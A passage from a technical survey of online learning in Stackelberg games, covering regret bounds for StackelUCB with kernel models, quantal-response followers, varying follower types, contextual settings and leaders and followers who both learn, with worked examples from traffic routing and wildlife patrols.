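The first term is the price of facing an adversary who chooses the types, and a leader that knew the response function would pay it too. The second covers bad luck in the leader's own draws. The third pays for learning the response function, and it contains the information gain

γ_T = max ½ ln det(I + K_T),

where the maximum runs over all ways of choosing T situations to observe. This is the most that T noisy observations could reveal about the function if it came from the Gaussian process.

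At one extreme, a thousand observations of the same situation give a γ of ½ ln 1001, or about 3.5. At the other, a thousand observations of situations with no similarity to one another give 500 ln 2, or about 347, because each observation adds as much information as the first. A kernel that lets the leader generalise widely keeps γ small, since the leader could already have predicted most of what it observes.

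For a leader with 41 commitments, 10,000 rounds and δ = 0.01, the first two terms are 136 and 152. If L = B = 1, s = 0.1 and the information gain has reached 10, the third term is about 1,950. Most of the guaranteed loss then comes from the leader not knowing how the followers respond.

The proof compares the leader with the best fixed commitment x\*. As long as the band holds, the optimistic payoff of x\* is at least its true payoff, so regret is at most

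Σₜ [ũₜ(x\*) − ũₜ(xₜ)] + Σₜ [ũₜ(xₜ) − u(xₜ, b(xₜ, θₜ))].

The first sum is the external regret of Hedge on the optimistic payoffs. Standard results bound it by the first two terms of the theorem, even if the adversary reacts to the leader's past play. The second sum measures how much the leader overrated the commitments it played, so overrating a commitment it never plays adds nothing. In round t the overestimate is at most L times the width of the band, or 2Lβₜσ. Playing a commitment narrows the band there and nearby, so the uncertainties at the commitments played cannot all stay large, and over T rounds they add up to at most 2√(Tγ_T).

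A leader that faces the same known type in every round has no adversary to guard against, so it can drop the weights and always play the commitment with the highest optimistic payoff. The first sum is then at most zero, and only the bound's third term remains. This rule resembles GP-UCB (Gaussian process upper confidence bound), the standard method for maximising an unknown function from noisy evaluations. GP-UCB picks the point where μ + βσ is highest. It models the function being maximised, whereas the rule of Sessa and colleagues models the response and calculates the payoff from it.

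### How the kernel affects the rate

The third term grows like γ_T√T, not √T as it appears to, because β_T contains the logarithm of a determinant that can be as large as 2γ_T. The bound is therefore sublinear only if γ_T grows more slowly than √T. *Maximum effective dimension and information gain* (Janz, Akhavan and Tsybakov, 2026) determines the growth of γ_T up to constant factors. For the squared exponential kernel, it is a power of log T, so the bound remains sublinear. For a Matérn kernel in d dimensions, it is T^(d/(2ν+d)), which is slower than √T only if ν > d/2. Here d counts the coordinates of the commitment and the type together, so it can be large. With ν = 5/2, five coordinates are enough to make the bound grow in proportion to T, and it then guarantees nothing.

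This conclusion is weaker if the situations come from a fixed, finite list of n. Then γ_T is at most (n/2) ln(1 + T/n) for any kernel whose similarities do not exceed 1, and this bound eventually grows logarithmically in T. But the bound helps only when T is much larger than n, and by then the leader has had time to try all n situations and hardly needs a model.

The weakness may be in the analysis. *On the Sublinear Regret of GP-UCB* (Whitehouse, Wu and Ramdas, 2023) shows that GP-UCB has sublinear regret for every Matérn kernel if λ grows at a suitable rate with the number of rounds. In the example with ν = 5/2 and five coordinates, the paper's bound grows like T^0.83. The result is proved only for GP-UCB, but the proof for the single-follower rule has much the same form.

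Another hope was to narrow the band, but Hu and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *Tight Sequential Confidence Intervals for Online Kernel Regression*, constructed a kernel for which any band of this form that is valid for every sampling strategy must widen like √γ_T. This is because the leader's choice of where to sample depends on earlier noise. A band that only had to cover sampling points fixed in advance could be much narrower. Whether the band can be narrowed for the Matérn and squared exponential kernels remains open.

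### Mixed commitments

Mixed strategies over m actions form a continuous simplex, and StackelUCB needs a finite list. Sessa and colleagues therefore lay a grid over the simplex, fine enough that rounding to the nearest grid point adds at most √(mT) to regret. This requires a limit L_b on how fast the response can change with the commitment. The grid has

(L(1 + L_b)√(mT))ᵐ

points. With L = L_b = 1 and 10,000 rounds, that is about 42 million points for three actions and about 10²⁸ for ten. Regret depends only on the logarithm of this number, so the bound remains reasonable, but the leader has to compute an optimistic payoff for every grid point in every round. Balcan and colleagues' earlier method for known follower types (2015) has the same exponential cost.

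### Two experiments

The first experiment uses a standard model of the road network of Sioux Falls, with 24 nodes and 76 edges. An operator wants to send 300 vehicles from one node to another without clogging the roads. It can send 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of them, split into three equal groups. Each group takes one of the three shortest routes, so there are 41 possible plans. The follower is the rest of the traffic. Its type lists the demand between each of the 552 ordered pairs of nodes, which is rescaled at random every round. Its response is the average congestion after the other drivers have seen the plan and chosen their routes. The operator's payoff is the number of vehicles it sends minus ten times the congestion, which it observes with noise.

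StackelUCB had much lower regret than EXP3 and came close to a version of Hedge that knows the response function. Sessa and colleagues also compare it with two fixed plans:

| Operator's strategy | Average congestion | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|
| All vehicles on the shortest route | 15.97 | 21,645.4 |
| No vehicles sent | 1.03 | −813.5 |
| StackelUCB | 3.51 | 25,330.5 |

StackelUCB earned 17% more than the shortest-route plan with less than a quarter of the congestion, but the test was fairly easy. The types were drawn at random, not chosen by an adversary. Congestion on each road rises with the fourth power of its traffic, and the kernels were polynomials of degree 3 or 4, so the model had roughly the right shape from the start. The kernel's parameters were also set using 100 random data points collected beforehand.

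In the second experiment, rangers protect a park divided into 25 cells. They commit to a probability of covering each cell, and poachers who know these probabilities choose the location they prefer, weighing animal density, distance from their starting point and the risk of meeting a patrol. The rangers choose among 525 strategies: 500 random mixtures and 25 that each cover a single cell. After each attack, they see only roughly where the poachers struck. Since they face the same poachers every round, the rangers use the single-follower rule, with a Matérn kernel.

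Averaged over 10 runs, the rule found the best of the 525 strategies in about 60 rounds, without trying most of them. It did better than a strategy designed for the worst possible poaching location and one optimised against a model fitted to 1,000 random observations. Those observations were spread over all strategies, whereas the online rule concentrated its trials on promising ones.

GP-UCB, which modelled the rangers' payoff directly, either settled on worse strategies or learned more slowly. One likely reason is that the payoff doesn't identify which cell was attacked, since attacks on many cells could give a payoff of 0.2. Knowing the attacked cell is more informative because the rangers can already calculate the payoff from the location and their coverage.

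Neither experiment used the theoretical band. In the traffic study, Sessa and colleagues set β to 0.5 by hand because they found the theoretical values too cautious. In the patrol study they tried several values, and the rule found the optimum consistently only when β was small enough. The regret theorem does not cover a band chosen this way. A narrow band reduces exploration when the response function is well behaved, but if the true response falls outside the band, the leader may reject the best commitment and never return to it.

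### Responses that jump

Smoothness is a strange assumption for a best responder, whose action can jump as the leader's strategy changes. In the Up/Down game, the follower plays Right (y = 1) up to p = 1/2 and Left (y = 0) beyond it. The function spaces of the squared exponential and Matérn kernels contain only continuous functions, so this step has no finite norm in any of them. The leader could approximate the step by a steady fall over a short interval of width w. But even for the roughest common Matérn kernel (ν = 1/2), the norm then grows like 1/√w as w shrinks, so placing the threshold a hundred times more precisely makes B about ten times larger. The fitted curve is also least reliable around p = 1/2, where the leader most needs accuracy. Binary search can locate the threshold in about log₂ T trials.

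The patrol experiment also violates the assumptions. As coverage changes, the poachers' favourite location can jump from one cell to another, and the rangers' payoff jumps when an attack crosses a cell border. The rule still worked, which is encouraging, but the theorem cannot explain why. In the traffic experiment, each group of drivers also switches abruptly between two routes, but the average over 552 groups and 76 roads changes much more gradually.

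Followers with a continuous choice often respond smoothly. In von Stackelberg's example, if the price is a − q₁ − q₂ and both firms have unit cost c, the second firm's best output is (a − c − q₁)/2, which falls by half a unit for every unit the first firm adds. A linear kernel with a constant term represents this response exactly, and its information gain grows only like log T. More generally, the best response changes continuously if the follower's payoff is continuous and has a single peak for each commitment, as it does when strictly concave in the follower's action.

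Maddux, Maljkovic and colleagues (2025), in *No-Regret Learning in Stackelberg Games with an Application to Electric Ride-Hailing*, rely on concavity to handle several followers. A public authority sets the price of charging electric vehicles in each district, and competing ride-hailing companies decide where to send their fleets. The companies' payoffs guarantee a unique equilibrium for every price list. The authority cannot see those payoffs, so it posts prices, waits until the market has roughly settled, and observes how far the distribution of vehicles is from its target. It fits a kernel model of this distance as a function of prices, then picks the prices with the lowest optimistic estimate. The model does not include the companies' response, as was also true of GP-UCB in the patrol experiment. This loses information, but the authority does not have to model each company. The regret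 bound has the familiar term β_T√(Tγ_T), plus a term for the market's failure to settle completely.

Maddux and colleagues simulate two districts and three companies over 25 rounds, the first five with random prices. The authority wants the vehicles split evenly between downtown and the outskirts, although downtown offers twice the revenue. Prices proportional to revenue give a squared distance of 0.22 from the target shares. The algorithm found prices of about 1.92 in the outskirts and 4.99 downtown, which reduced the squared distance to 0.00006. When the market stopped well short of equilibrium, the best squared distance was still only 0.0013. They set β to 0.2 by hand.

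### Quantal response

A follower with finitely many actions responds smoothly if it sometimes makes mistakes, and makes small mistakes more often than costly ones. The quantal response model expresses this with a logit formula. Against commitment x, the follower plays action j with probability

exp(α v(x, j)) / Σₖ exp(α v(x, k)).

The follower chooses at random when α = 0 and comes closer to always choosing the best response as α grows. In *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games*, Wu, Fang and colleagues (2022) cite experiments with people that estimated α at 7.6, and others that estimated it at between 4 and 16, for payoffs scaled between 0 and 1.

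With α = 7.6, the leader's prospects in the Up/Down game change as follows.

| Probability of Up | Leader's payoff, exact best response | Chance of Right, quantal response | Leader's payoff, quantal response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 99.9% | 3.00 |
| 0.28 | 3.28 | 97% | 3.21 |
| 0.4 | 3.4 | 82% | 3.04 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 50% | 2.50 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 18% | 1.96 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.1% | 2.00 |

The leader's payoff now declines gradually around p = 1/2 instead of dropping abruptly, and the best commitment falls to about 0.28. A leader that keeps to the textbook optimum of 1/2 earns 2.5, less than it would get from always playing Down.

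The wrong opponent model can reduce the leader's payoff by far more than that. Wu and colleagues describe a game in which one follower action always gives the follower 0.9 and the other always gives 1. A leader that assumes an exact best response expects only the second action, so it picks the row that earns 1.1 against that action. But that row earns −99 against the first action, while the leader's other row earns 100 against the first and 0.9 against the second. With α = 7.6, the follower plays the first action about 32% of the time, so the leader loses about 31 per round on average, when the other row would have gained about 32.

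Quantal responses are also more informative than best responses, because their frequencies show how much the follower prefers one action to another as well as which one it prefers. The logarithm of the odds between two actions equals α times the difference in their payoffs, which is linear in x. In the Up/Down game, odds of 82 to 18 at p = 0.4 mean that Right is worth 0.2 more than Left, and the reverse odds at p = 0.6 mean that Left is worth 0.2 more. Linear interpolation between these two points gives the threshold of 1/2 without any search.

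If the leader could see the follower's exact probabilities, m linearly independent commitments would be enough to recover every payoff difference, however many actions the follower has. Wu and colleagues show that a leader who sees only the actions played needs, for typical values of α, on the order of mn/ε² rounds, up to logarithmic factors, to estimate the payoffs to within ε. The exponential lower bound of Peng and colleagues does not apply, because a quantal follower occasionally plays even an action that is a best response only in a tiny region. This advantage shrinks as α grows, because a nearly perfect follower makes so few mistakes that the leader needs many rounds to measure their frequency.

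The approach extends beyond one-shot rounds. *Actions Speak What You Want* (2023) learns a follower's payoffs from logit choices in games whose state changes as the players act, and *Responding to Promises* (2024) studies quantal followers with memory.

Researchers on security games have also modeled other departures from rationality. In the patrol experiment, poachers misjudge probabilities along an S-shaped curve. With the parameters that Sessa and colleagues use, they treat a 10% chance of coverage as 0.3% and a 50% chance as 67%. Rangers who expected this would avoid spreading patrols thinly, since poachers would mostly ignore light coverage.

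A behavioural model with few parameters needs little data. Wu and colleagues cite a result by Haghtalab and others that three defender strategies are enough to recover an attacker's payoffs in security games under quantal response, if those payoffs are linear. A flexible model needs much more. When Sinha and colleagues (2016) assumed only that the attacker's behaviour changes at a limited rate, the data they needed grew exponentially with the number of actions. Their guarantee also covers only patrols drawn from the same distribution as the past data. A leader that uses such a model to look for a better patrol will tend to pick one unlike those it has tried, which the guarantee doesn't cover. StackelUCB's wide bands around untried commitments are meant to make it try such a patrol and correct the model if the prediction was wrong.

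## Followers whose type changes from round to round

Airport police may face drug smugglers one week and thieves the next, and a patrol that works well against one group may work badly against the other. The leader's best commitment depends on how often each type comes up, so learning one follower's response regions is not enough. How hard the best commitment is to learn depends on whether the types arrive at random or in an order that an adversary picks, whether the leader knows each type's payoffs, and whether it sees the type after the round. The followers are still myopic and play exact best responses.

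Suppose the Up/Down game has two follower types. Type A has the payoffs used so far and plays Right when p, the probability of Up, is at most 0.5. Type B earns 4 instead of 1 when the outcome is Down and Right, so it plays Right up to p = 0.8.

| Probability of Up | Type A plays | Type B plays | Leader's payoff against A | Leader's payoff against B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Right | Right | 3 | 3 |
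| 0.5 | Right | Right | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 0.8 | Left | Right | 1.8 | 3.8 |
| 1 | Left | Left | 2 | 2 |

If a share q of the followers are type B, the leader earns 1.8 + 2q on average at p = 0.8. This is more than 3.5 only if q exceeds 0.85, so the leader should play 0.8 if type B is that common and 0.5 otherwise.

### Known types in any order

Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2015), in *Commitment Without Regrets*, studied a defender of n targets who faces K attacker types. The defender knows the payoffs of every type, but an adversary chooses the order in which the types arrive. The benchmark is the best fixed commitment, as in the definition of Stackelberg regret.

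An experts algorithm such as exponential weights needs a finite list of options, but the defender has infinitely many possible commitments. Balcan and colleagues therefore divide the space of commitments along the indifference hyperplanes of all the types. Within each region, every type's response is fixed, so the defender's total payoff against any sequence of attackers is highest at a corner, as it was with a single follower. The defender therefore needs to consider only the corners, which in the two-type game are the four values in the table. If an attacker breaks ties in a way that excludes a corner from the region, the defender uses a point just inside the region.

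Under type feedback, the defender sees who attacked and can calculate what every commitment on the list would have earned. It runs the experts algorithm on these payoffs, and its regret is at most of order

√(T n²K log(nK)).

With 10 targets and 5 types, the count in the proof allows the list to contain about 10³⁷ commitments. But regret depends on the logarithm of that number, which is about 85. Over T = 10,000 rounds, √(85T) is about 920, while payoffs between −1 and 1 allow a regret of up to 20,000.

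The guarantee holds even if the adversary adapts to the defender's past commitments and knows the probabilities the defender will use to draw the next one. The defender can also choose among experts algorithms. One option, Follow the Lazy Leader, keeps the same commitment for about √T rounds on average, which gives attackers time to watch the patrols before they respond.

But updating 10³⁷ weights is infeasible. *Learning in Auctions* (2015) gives a method that avoids this. Before each round, the defender adds a random number of imaginary attackers of each type to its record of past attackers, then plays the best commitment against the enlarged record. Regret is at most 2√(KT), whatever the number of targets. The method runs in polynomial time if the defender has a fast way to compute the best commitment against a given mix of types, but computing that commitment is NP-hard in general.

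Both bounds grow with K, and Balcan and colleagues show that some limit on the number of types is necessary. In their example, a single guard covers target 1 with probability p and target 3 otherwise. The defender loses 1 if either of these is attacked and nothing if target 2 is attacked. Each attacker type strikes target 2 if p lies in that type's interval, and target 1 or 3 otherwise. The first attacker's interval is one half of the range from 0 to 1, and each later attacker's interval is one half of the previous one. If a coin toss picks the half each time, the defender guesses wrong in half the rounds and loses T/2 on average. Any p in the last interval also lies in all the earlier ones, so the defender would have lost nothing by committing to it in every round. The construction uses almost 2ᵀ⁺¹ types, and learning the type after each round does not help the defender, because the next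 coin toss is independent of it.

### When the leader sees only the action

Leaders often cannot tell which type of follower they have just faced. *Regret Minimization in Stackelberg Games with Side Information* (Harris, Wu and Balcan, 2024) gives two examples. A failed cyberattack can be hard to trace to an organisation, and rangers may never see a poacher who succeeds.

In the two-type game, the leader learns nothing about the mix of types from the follower's actions at p = 0.5, because both types play Right. To learn about the mix, it has to play between 0.5 and 0.8, where A plays Left and B plays Right. If the types are equally common, each trial at 0.8 lowers the leader's payoff by 0.7 on average. If an adversary chooses the types, the leader can never stop testing, because type B might become common while the leader plays 0.5 and sees only Right.

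Balcan and colleagues divide the T rounds into Z blocks and update the experts algorithm once per block. In up to K randomly chosen rounds of each block, the defender plays a test commitment and records only whether the attacker struck one particular target. These yes-or-no observations are enough to estimate what every commitment on the list would have earned in that block.

This works because the payoff of a commitment depends only on how often each group of attackers came, where a group is the set of types that attack the same target in response to that commitment. Each group can be written as a row of K zeros and ones. One can always choose at most K of these rows, called a barycentric spanner, so that every other row is a weighted sum of them with weights between −1 and 1. Estimating how often the chosen groups came therefore also gives estimates for all the others, and the limit on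 the weights keeps the estimated payoffs between −nK and nK.

The tests cost on the order of KZ in total. The experts algorithm makes only Z updates, each covering T/Z rounds, so its regret grows like T/√Z. Choosing Z of order T^(2/3) balances the two costs, and total regret is at most of order

T^(2/3) nK log^(1/3)(nK).

With 10 targets and 5 types, and ignoring constants, the bound is about 37,000 over 10,000 rounds, which is more than the defender could lose. It becomes informative only after about 61,000 rounds. Unlike the bound for type feedback, it holds only if the adversary fixes the sequence of attackers in advance.

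Bernasconi and others (2023) later reduced T^(2/3) to √T, according to *Nearly-Optimal Bandit Learning in Stackelberg Games with Side Information* (Balcan, Bernasconi and colleagues, 2025). They represented each commitment by the payoffs it earns against each type. In the two-type game, p = 0.5 becomes (3.5, 3.5) and p = 0.8 becomes (1.8, 3.8). If types A and B occur with frequencies 1 − q and q, the leader's average payoff is the sum of the two entries weighted by these frequencies. The leader knows the entries and has to learn only the weights. This is a linear bandit problem, for which good algorithms already exist.

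When types arrive at random, one such algorithm keeps a range of plausible weights and plays the commitment whose best-case payoff over that range is highest. In the two-type game, the leader would play 0.8 as long as q might exceed 0.85, and then switch to 0.5. If the true q is 0.5, a few dozen rounds at 0.8 are enough to rule out values above 0.85.

### Several followers and an unknown mix

The number of possible type combinations grows quickly with the number of followers the leader faces at once. Personnat and colleagues consider F followers, each with one of K types and n actions. In each round, a new combination of types is drawn from an unknown distribution. The leader has m actions and knows the payoffs of every type. Each follower's payoff depends on its own action and the leader's, but not on the other followers' actions.

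With 20 followers and 5 possible types each, there are about 95 trillion combinations of types. Estimating how often each one occurs would take far too long. This approach gives a regret bound of order √(K^F · T), where K is the number of types per follower, F is the number of followers, and T is the number of rounds.

The leader can do much better, because it needs to estimate payoffs accurately, not type frequencies. The followers' indifference hyperplanes divide the space of commitments into at most order (FKn²)ᵐ regions, which grows only polynomially with F when m is fixed. Since the leader's payoff is linear in each region, t past rounds are enough to estimate the payoff of every commitment to within about √(m log(FKnt)/t). Under type feedback, the leader can therefore play the commitment that would have earned the most against all the followers so far. It does not need to experiment,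 since it sees the followers' types whatever it plays.

Personnat and colleagues prove the following bounds, leaving out logarithmic factors.

| | Type feedback, independent types | Type feedback, correlated types | Action feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret at most | √(min{m, FK} · T) | √(min{m, Kᶠ} · T) | min{√(m(FKn²)ᵐ), Kᶠ} · √T |
| Regret at least | √(min{m, FK} · T) | √(min{m, FK} · T) | √(min{m, FK} · T) |

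Under action feedback, the leader treats each region as a single option. Each type responds the same way to every commitment in a region, so observing the actions in one round improves the estimates for the whole region. The leader picks the region with the highest optimistic payoff and plays the commitment in it that looks best. But what it learns in one region does not carry over to the others, so the bound grows with the number of regions. The alternative bound, Kᶠ√T, comes from the linear bandit approach.

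For 20 followers with 5 types and 4 actions each, and a leader with 3 actions, the type-feedback bound over 10,000 rounds is about 675, ignoring constants. The better of the two action-feedback bounds is about 111,000√T, which is uninformative for the first 12 billion rounds. The lower bound is the same for both kinds of feedback, so the gap may come from the algorithms rather than the problem. Whether some algorithm achieves √T times a polynomial in F, K and m under action feedback is open. If one exists, its running time must grow exponentially with m unless P = NP.

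### Contexts that both players see

The best commitment may also depend on circumstances. Migration patterns change which animals are easy to poach, and the cargo on a flight affects how much damage an attack would do. In the model of Harris and colleagues, both players see these circumstances, called the context, before the leader commits, and the context can affect both players' payoffs. The benchmark is now the best policy, where a policy assigns a commitment to each context.

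No algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret against this benchmark if an adversary chooses both the contexts and the types, even if the leader knows every type's payoffs and sees the type after each round. Suppose the context is a number between 0 and 1, and the follower is type B above some unknown cutoff and type A below it. The adversary can always present a number in the middle of the range where the cutoff might still lie. The leader can then only guess the type, although a policy based on the right cutoff would have been correct in every round. The argument resembles the one with the shrinking intervals, but two types are enough here because the context can take infinitely many values.

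Learning becomes possible when either the contexts or the types arrive at random. If the types are random, the leader estimates their frequencies and plays the best commitment for the current context. If the contexts are random, it runs an experts algorithm over a list of policies, each optimal for some mix of types. The list contains at most about Tᴷ policies, so the logarithm of its size is at most about K log T. The regret bounds below again omit logarithmic factors.

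| Contexts | Types | Type feedback | Action feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Adversarial | order T | order T |
| Adversarial | Random | min{K, n}√T | K√T |
| Random | Adversarial | √(KT) | order √T for a given game |

Harris and colleagues obtained regret of order T^(2/3) under action feedback, but only when the context did not affect the followers' payoffs. Balcan, Bernasconi and colleagues removed this restriction and improved the regret to order √T with the linear bandit approach. The leader computes the payoff entries for each commitment after seeing the context, while the weights it must learn are the same in every context.

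Adversarial contexts are less of a problem if the type depends on them in a simple enough way. Balcan, Fragkia and Harris (2025), in *Learning in Structured Stackelberg Games*, assume that the type is a function of the context and that the leader knows a class of functions containing the right one. For example, the leader may know that each of three contexts corresponds to a different one of three types. After seeing two of the pairs, it can work out the third, so it mispredicts the type at most twice, however long the game lasts. If the type instead depends on whether a real-valued context is above an unknown cutoff, the number of mispredictions has no such limit.

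Learning theory measures how hard the follower's type is to predict by the Littlestone dimension, the number of mispredictions that an adversary can force on the best possible learner. But a misprediction does not reduce the leader's payoff in contexts where the same commitment is best against every type. The paper therefore replaces the Littlestone dimension with a Stackelberg-Littlestone dimension, which measures lost payoff. The new dimension determines the best achievable regret, and it can be finite when the Littlestone dimension is infinite.

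### Unknown payoffs under action feedback

All the results so far assume that the leader knows what each type wants. Bollini and colleagues drop this assumption for types that arrive at random, and the difference between type feedback and action feedback becomes much larger.

Their negative result uses a game in which the leader has three actions and the follower has four. One of the follower's actions is good and earns the leader 1, while the other three are bad and earn it nothing. Splitting each side of the triangle of commitments into 2ᴮ equal parts divides it into 2²ᴮ small triangles. In one of these, every follower type plays the good action, but the leader does not know which small triangle it is.

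With a single type, this triangle would be easy to find, because the leader could infer from each bad action which side of the triangle its commitment was on. Bollini and colleagues prevent this by using three equally likely types that associate the bad actions with different sides. Whenever the leader misses the triangle, each type plays a different bad action, so the leader sees one of the three at random and learns nothing about the direction. The best it can do is try the corners of the small triangles, and each failure rules out at most six triangles. For B = 10 there are about a million triangles, and after 43,690 rounds the leader still has at least a 75% chance of having earned nothing.

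Bollini and colleagues state the result as regret of order 2²ᴸ over a horizon of the same order, where L is the number of bits in a payoff. This rules out any guarantee of the form √T times a polynomial in L, because √T is only about 2ᴸ at that horizon. For every T there is also a game in which regret is proportional to T, so no-regret is unattainable under action feedback in the sense that no sublinear guarantee holds for all payoffs regardless of their precision.

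The result does not rule out vanishing average regret in a particular game over a much longer horizon. In the games of the proof, the leader can try all the small triangles, which takes at most order 2²ᴸ rounds, and then earn 1 in every later round. The exponent 2L is somewhat too large, because writing the payoffs as fractions takes about 2B bits, half for the numerator and half for the denominator, so L bits allow only about 2ᴸ triangles. For 32-bit payoffs that is about 4 billion, whereas Bollini and colleagues quote 2⁶⁴. Even 4 billion is far more rounds than most leaders will ever play.

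### Unknown payoffs under type feedback

Type feedback makes the same games easy because the leader can follow one type at a time. That type's bad actions again show which direction to search, so a binary search works. Letchford and colleagues had already suggested searching separately for each type, by repeating a commitment until the right type appears. But if a type appears once in a thousand rounds, each query for that type takes about a thousand rounds, and the leader may be playing a poor commitment throughout.

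The algorithm of Bollini and colleagues avoids this by ignoring rare types until they affect the payoff enough to matter. It runs in epochs, each with an error level ε that starts at 1/K. In each epoch, the leader does the following.

1. **Estimate the type frequencies.** It plays any one of the remaining commitments for about log(K/δ)/ε² rounds, where δ is the accepted risk of failure, and counts the types. With high probability, every estimate is then within ε of the true frequency. A type counts as common if its estimated frequency is at least 2ε.
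2. **Learn the response regions.** For each type that has newly become common, it runs the search of Bacchiocchi and colleagues on the remaining commitments. Each query takes on the order of 1/ε rounds, because the leader has to wait for the right type. It already knows the regions of the types that became common in earlier epochs.
3. **Prune the commitments.** It estimates the payoff of every remaining commitment from the common types alone, and discards those that fall short of the best by more than a fixed multiple of Kε. With high probability an optimal commitment survives, and every survivor is within 14Kε of the optimum.
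4. **Halve the error.** It replaces ε with ε/2 and starts the next epoch.

Leaving out the rare types is safe because each has a true frequency of at most 3ε, so together they change the average payoff by at most 3Kε. Any rare type that matters for finer distinctions will count as common in a later epoch.

The regret follows from the length of the epochs. From the second epoch on, every commitment that the leader plays has survived the previous pruning, so it loses at most 28Kε per round. Step 1 takes about 1/ε² rounds and therefore costs about K/ε. As usual when a leader halves its error from stage to stage, the last epoch dominates, and the total is of order K²√T. Step 2 takes a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε, so it costs about the same amount in every epoch. There are only about log T epochs, which means that learning the payoffs adds only a logarithmic term in T. With probability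 at least 1 − δ, and up to logarithmic factors, regret is at most

K² log(K/δ)√T + β log² T,

where β is roughly

Kᵐ⁺² n²ᵐ⁺² (m⁷L log(1/δ) + (Kn + m)ᵐ).

The number of bits, L, now enters only as a factor in β, whereas under action feedback it was in the exponent. No algorithm can improve on √T, since the lower bound of Personnat and colleagues applies even to a leader who knows the payoffs. The algorithm requires the types to arrive at random but, unlike StackelUCB, does not require smooth responses.

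For realistic horizons, β is likely to matter more than √T. Even in a small game with two leader actions, two follower actions, two types, 10-bit payoffs and δ = 0.01, β is about 6 million, so the bound is uninformative for at least the first 6 million rounds.

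## When both players are still learning their payoffs

Every follower so far has known its own payoffs. But a customer trying a new service, or a driver facing a new toll, has to learn them from experience, as the leader does. Both players then learn from noisy rewards at the same time. Neither tries to mislead the other, but the follower makes mistakes. It makes fewer as the game goes on, so the response function that the leader is trying to learn keeps changing.

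### How much a small mistake costs

In the Up/Down game, a follower that even slightly overestimates its payoff from Left at p = 1/2 plays Left, and the leader's payoff drops from 3.5 to 1.5. The leader can protect itself by lowering p to 1/2 − d. Right is then worth 2d more than Left to the follower, so the follower still plays Right if it misjudges the difference by less than 2d, and the leader earns 3.5 − d.

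Suppose the rewards have a standard deviation of 1, and the follower has tried each action 200 times at p = 0.4. Its estimate of the difference between the two mean rewards has a standard error of 0.1. The true difference is 0.2, so the follower ranks the actions wrongly about 2% of the time. The leader loses 0.1 per round by playing 0.4 instead of moving close to 1/2, and about 0.05 per round through the follower's mistakes. As the follower gathers more data, the leader can move p closer to 1/2.

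Backing off does not always help. *Sample-Efficient Learning of Stackelberg Equilibria in General-Sum Games* (Bai, Jin and colleagues, 2021) uses a game of the following form.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Risky** | 1, 0.501 | 0, 0.499 |
| **Safe** | 0.5, 1 | 0.5, 1 |

The follower's best response to Risky is Left, so the Stackelberg value is 1. But a follower that cannot tell Left's payoff of 0.501 from Right's 0.499 may well play Right, and then the leader gets nothing. Mixing in some Safe makes this worse, because the follower's margin shrinks to 0.002x when the leader plays Risky with probability x. The leader can fully protect itself only by playing Safe every time, which gives up half the Stackelberg value. If each reward is either 0 or 1, the follower needs about half a million trials of each response to Risky before the margin is twice its standard error.

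### The gap that noise leaves

Bai and colleagues pair this game with a second one in which 0.501 and 0.499 are swapped. In the second game, the follower's best response to Risky is Right, so the leader should play Safe. For any number of samples N, they set the follower's margin to about 1/√(13.5N), which is too small to detect reliably from N samples. In at least one of the two games, any algorithm then picks the wrong row with probability at least 1/3, which lowers the leader's payoff by 0.5. This holds even when a single algorithm chooses both players' actions and sees both players' rewards, and so has more information than two separate players would.

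The margin in this argument depends on N. In a game with a fixed margin, a learner with enough data would eventually identify the right row. The theorem rules out a guarantee that, like the √T bounds in earlier sections, covers all games at once and improves with the number of samples.

Bai and colleagues therefore measure how much of the Stackelberg value depends on the follower being exactly right. Let φ_ε(x) be the leader's lowest payoff from commitment x when the follower may play any action within ε of its best. The gap is

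gap_ε = max over x of φ₀(x) − max over x of φ_ε(x),

with suprema in place of maxima where no commitment attains them. In the Up/Down game, the leader has to back off by ε/2 to make Right safe, so the gap is ε/2 for small ε and disappears as the estimates improve. In the Risky/Safe game, the gap is zero when ε is below 0.002 and jumps to 0.5 at 0.002.

Bai and colleagues' algorithm samples every pair of actions about 1/ε² times, up to a logarithmic factor. For each commitment, it lists the follower actions whose estimated payoff is within 3ε/4 of the best, then picks the commitment with the highest worst-case leader payoff over its list. With m leader actions and n follower actions, on the order of mn/ε² samples are enough to get within gap_ε + ε of the Stackelberg value. If each player has ten actions and ε = 0.05, mn/ε² is 40,000. They also prove a matching lower bound, up to logarithmic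 factors, for leaders that use pure commitments.

The gap is small when the players' interests are exactly opposed or exactly shared, because two responses that are nearly equal for the follower are then nearly equal for the leader too. A large gap requires responses that are nearly equal for the follower but very different for the leader.

### When each player learns alone

A central algorithm can order the follower to try a bad response to gain information, but when the players learn separately, neither can give that order, and each also cares about what it earns while learning. *Impact of Decentralized Learning on Player Utilities in Stackelberg Games* (Donahue, Immorlica and colleagues, 2024) studies two players who each see only their own noisy rewards. The leader commits to a pure action, which the follower observes. The natural benchmark for each player is its own payoff in the Stackelberg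 equilibrium, and the aim is for both players to have low regret against that benchmark.

They use two games that differ only in the follower's payoff from Top and Right to show that this aim cannot be achieved.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0.6, δ | 0.2, 0 in game 1 or 2δ in game 2 |
| **Bottom** | 0.5, 0.6 | 0.4, 0.4 |

In game 1, the follower answers Top with Left, so the leader should play Top and earn 0.6. In game 2, the follower answers Top with Right, so the leader should play Bottom, which earns the leader 0.5 and the follower 0.6. If δ is small compared with 1/√T, the players cannot reliably tell the games apart within T rounds.

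If the players play Top in the same share x of rounds in both games, the leader loses at least 0.1(1 − x) per round in game 1, and the follower loses about 0.6x per round in game 2. No choice of x makes both losses smaller than about 0.086, so for any pair of algorithms, at least one player has regret proportional to T in one of the games.

### A benchmark that tolerates errors

Donahue and colleagues replace the benchmark with one that allows for errors by the other player. Let B_ε(a) be the follower actions within ε of the best response to leader action a. The leader's tolerant benchmark is

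β₁ = min over ε ≤ γ of [ max over a of min over b in B_ε(a) of u(a, b) + ε ].

The expression in brackets adds ε to the payoff the leader could secure against a follower that errs by up to ε. Without this added term, the benchmark would always use the largest permitted error, γ. The term ensures that allowing for larger errors lowers the benchmark only if the payoff the leader could secure falls by more than ε rises.

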